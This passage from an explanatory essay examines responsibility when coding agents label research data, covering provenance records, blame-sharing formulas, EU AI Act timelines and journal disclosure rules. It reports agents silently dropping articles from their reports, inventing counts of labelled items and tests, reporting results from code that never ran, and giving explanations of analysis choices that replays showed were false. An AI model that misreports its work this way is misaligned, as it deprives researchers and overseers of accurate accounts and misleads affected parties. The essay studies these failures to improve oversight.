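This error would have been easiest to catch during validation, since finding it takes only a count. A second model reviewing the agent's report would probably have missed it, because the report did not mention the exclusions. Shi and DiFranzo therefore did not automatically count another call to the same model as independent validation. They looked for a checker that had different evidence or the authority to stop the work.

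Correcting labels is easier than undoing their effects. An agent can label 200 more articles in minutes, but by then other newspapers may have repeated a claim based on the original labels.

The last stage is the hardest, because the newspaper never delegated anything. It did not see the prompt, it has no account with the agent's supplier, and it may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear acknowledgement in 30 of the 63 documents that agents affect people other than their users, but these documents rarely gave those people any way to respond. Publishing the number of articles labelled would help a great deal in this case. If the paper reports that 800 of the second newspaper's articles were labelled, the newspaper can compare that number with its own archive.

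Releasing the full log of a project on students' tutoring chats, like the one Chen and colleagues ran, would expose the students. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience only what it needs, with each version linked to the same underlying record. They also accept that minor actions may not need all seven stages. They have not tested whether the scheme improves outcomes.

### A provenance record for labels

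The records in the table are parts of what researchers call provenance. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's harms without it. They want provenance to have three properties:

- Quantifiability: it measures how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to the harm.
- Traceability: it ties responsibility to verified records of what the system did and what each party knew.
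- Interventionability: the system produces it continuously, so that someone can step in before the harm is done.

Hu and colleagues have in mind agents that combine parts from many suppliers, where every part can pass its own safety review and the combination can still break a rule. A labelling project is simpler, and most of its record consists of files that the researcher can save:

| Item | What to save | What it helps to settle |
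|---|---|---|
| Data version | A fixed copy of the articles, with every exclusion and the reason for it | Whether the agent labelled everything |
| Codebook version | Each version, with its date | Which definition produced a given label |
| Model and prompt | The exact model, settings and prompt, plus the raw output | Whether a surprising label came from the model or from later processing |
| Code | Every script that ran, with its output | Whether the reported numbers came from real calculations |
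| Rejected alternatives | Other methods, prompts and codebooks tried, and whether results were visible at the time | How much room there was to select a result |
| Human approvals | Who approved which version, when, and what they looked at | Whether a person made the decision or only saw it |

Fang and colleagues recommend recording the model version and prompt, but warn that old versions of commercial models can be difficult to recover. The raw output therefore matters, because it may be the only remaining evidence of how the original model labelled the data. They also advise researchers to decide before labelling how closely an LLM must agree with the reference labels. A dated record of that target would show that nobody lowered it after seeing the score.

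Rejected alternatives are the hardest item to record, because an agent may consider an option and drop it without running anything. The agent's own tally is a poor substitute for automatic logging. GPT-6.1-Sol, for example, gave widely varying counts of its tests.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that such records are expensive and favour large companies. They answer that lack of trust limits the use of agents more than the cost of records does. They cite research on driverless cars, which found that lack of public trust limited adoption more than the technology did. This is only an analogy, but the objection is weak for labelling because most of the record is text files that software can save automatically.

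### What the agent's own account is worth

A researcher facing the newspaper's complaint might ask the agent why it dropped the articles. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may take an action and produce the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence that justify it. If the agent misunderstood the task, all three can contain the same misunderstanding.

The weight an account deserves depends on the claims in it. A claim about files and numbers, such as "I labelled 1,800 articles", is easy to check against the saved output. In Lee and colleagues' runs, this check would have exposed the invented counts.

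Claims about reasons are much harder to check. According to GPT-6-Luna's log, results had not driven its choice of analysis, and it took 1,000 replays to show that they had. The explanation may have sounded sincere but had no connection to what drove the choice, and the log alone would not have revealed this. Anthropic's auto mode is suitably cautious in withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier that judges its actions.

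An agent's admissions are generally more useful than its reassurances. When an agent reports that a finding failed a stricter test, or that a reference label looks wrong, it gives people something specific to investigate. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' project, such a report led people to a real error. But a report with no admissions is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, as when the agent's report didn't mention the missing articles.

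### Dividing the responsibility

Shavit and colleagues and the EU AI Act define "deployer" differently. For Shavit and colleagues, it is the company that builds a product around a model. In the Act, it is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and the company that puts the system on the market is the "provider". A university that labels articles with Claude Code is a user under Shavit and colleagues' definitions and a deployer under the Act.

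Hu and colleagues propose to calculate each party's share of responsibility. They start with its causal contribution:

contribution = probability of the harm, given what happened − probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions

A party is responsible for a harm in proportion to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ignorance is no excuse if a reasonably informed party in the same role would have known. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

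With an agent, someone can at least try to estimate these probabilities by running it again. Suppose the false gap between the newspapers appears in 18 of 20 repeat runs (90%). When the researcher's instructions require approval for exclusions, it appears in 2 of 20 (10%), so the researcher's contribution is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the product automatically warns about skipped files, it appears in 10 of 20 (50%), so the company's contribution is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If both could have foreseen the problem and they share all the responsibility, the researcher bears two-thirds of it and the company one-third.

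These shares are less objective than they look, because they depend on what replaces each party's decisions. If the company's product had refused to skip any file without permission, the false gap might never have appeared, and the company's contribution would have been 0.9. Someone also has to judge what each party could have foreseen.

Hu and colleagues' experiments do not close this gap. Their software monitored agents in four sets of test tasks and predicted from the early steps which runs would fail, much better than chance. This could help stop a bad run, but dividing the blame for a failure is a different problem. In their worked example, an agent enters a badly chosen search term, and they attribute this to the developer of its search tool by their own judgement, without calculating a contribution.

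They also overstate their case in calling explicit provenance a necessary condition for responsible agentic AI. People can agree in advance who will answer for a result, as authors do when they put their names on a paper. The newspaper then knows whom to contact, whatever the log contains. People still need provenance to find out what went wrong and fix it.

It would be sensible to divide responsibility for labels in advance, according to what each party controls. The researcher who delegates should answer for the codebook, the exclusions and the published claim, because only the researcher can decide what a label such as "hostile" was supposed to mean. The company that builds the product should answer for whether its log is complete and its permission limits work. The model's developer should answer for the model's known tendencies, such as reporting results from code that never ran, and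 for warning people about them.

Responsibility is harder to divide for products that businesses configure themselves. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business cannot inspect the model. Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act's split between provider and deployer breaks down when an organisation takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. The Act's definitions offer more of an answer than Osmond and Jego allow. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, including for their own use. An organisation that assembles its own agent could therefore be both provider and deployer, although it is unclear how much blame would remain with the model's developer.

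### What EU law requires, and when

The AI Act's duty of human oversight does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Rule | Who it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers | In force |
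| Design systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III; from 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Assign competent oversight, monitor the system and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| AI Liability Directive | Would have made it easier to claim damages | Proposed in 2022; never became law |

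Hu and colleagues write about the last of these as if it were law, but they cite the proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that one of the standards, on quality management, appeared that month and that the rest were still in development.

Once the oversight duty applies, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the amended text. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart will not prove oversight. The evidence it lists includes a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and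 a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Little of this would help the newspaper. A study of how two papers cover immigration is probably not a high-risk use, though labelling job applicants as suitable or unsuitable probably would be. Nobody would press a stop button over an exclusion they hadn't noticed. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for research, where objections can arrive years after publication.

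The Act also exempts AI systems built and used purely for scientific research and development, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An agent that a university builds only for its own studies would probably qualify. Claude Code and Codex are general products, so using them in a study probably wouldn't exempt them. Data protection law applies either way if the labels concern identifiable people.

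The July regulation added the word "agentic" to the Act, but only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that will assess high-risk systems. The list places "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies without defining it.

### What journals ask of authors

Editorial rules matter more than the AI Act for most academic labelling. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also said that authors who use AI to collect or analyse data should disclose which tool they used and how, and that they remain responsible for what it produced. This guidance is not law, and journals set their own rules.

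Under that guidance, the researcher has to answer for the missing articles even if the agent never mentioned them. The guidance is much less specific about evidence. The sentence "We used a coding agent to label the articles" arguably counts as disclosure, but it would not help an editor judge the newspaper's complaint. Desai and colleagues' review suggests that journals have not filled this gap, since even leading ones published some LLM labels with no reported validation.

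When authors submit a paper, an editor could ask for the provenance record and the number of articles they collected and labelled from each newspaper. In this case, the figures for the second newspaper would have been 1,000 collected and 800 labelled, and a reviewer could have asked about the difference before publication.
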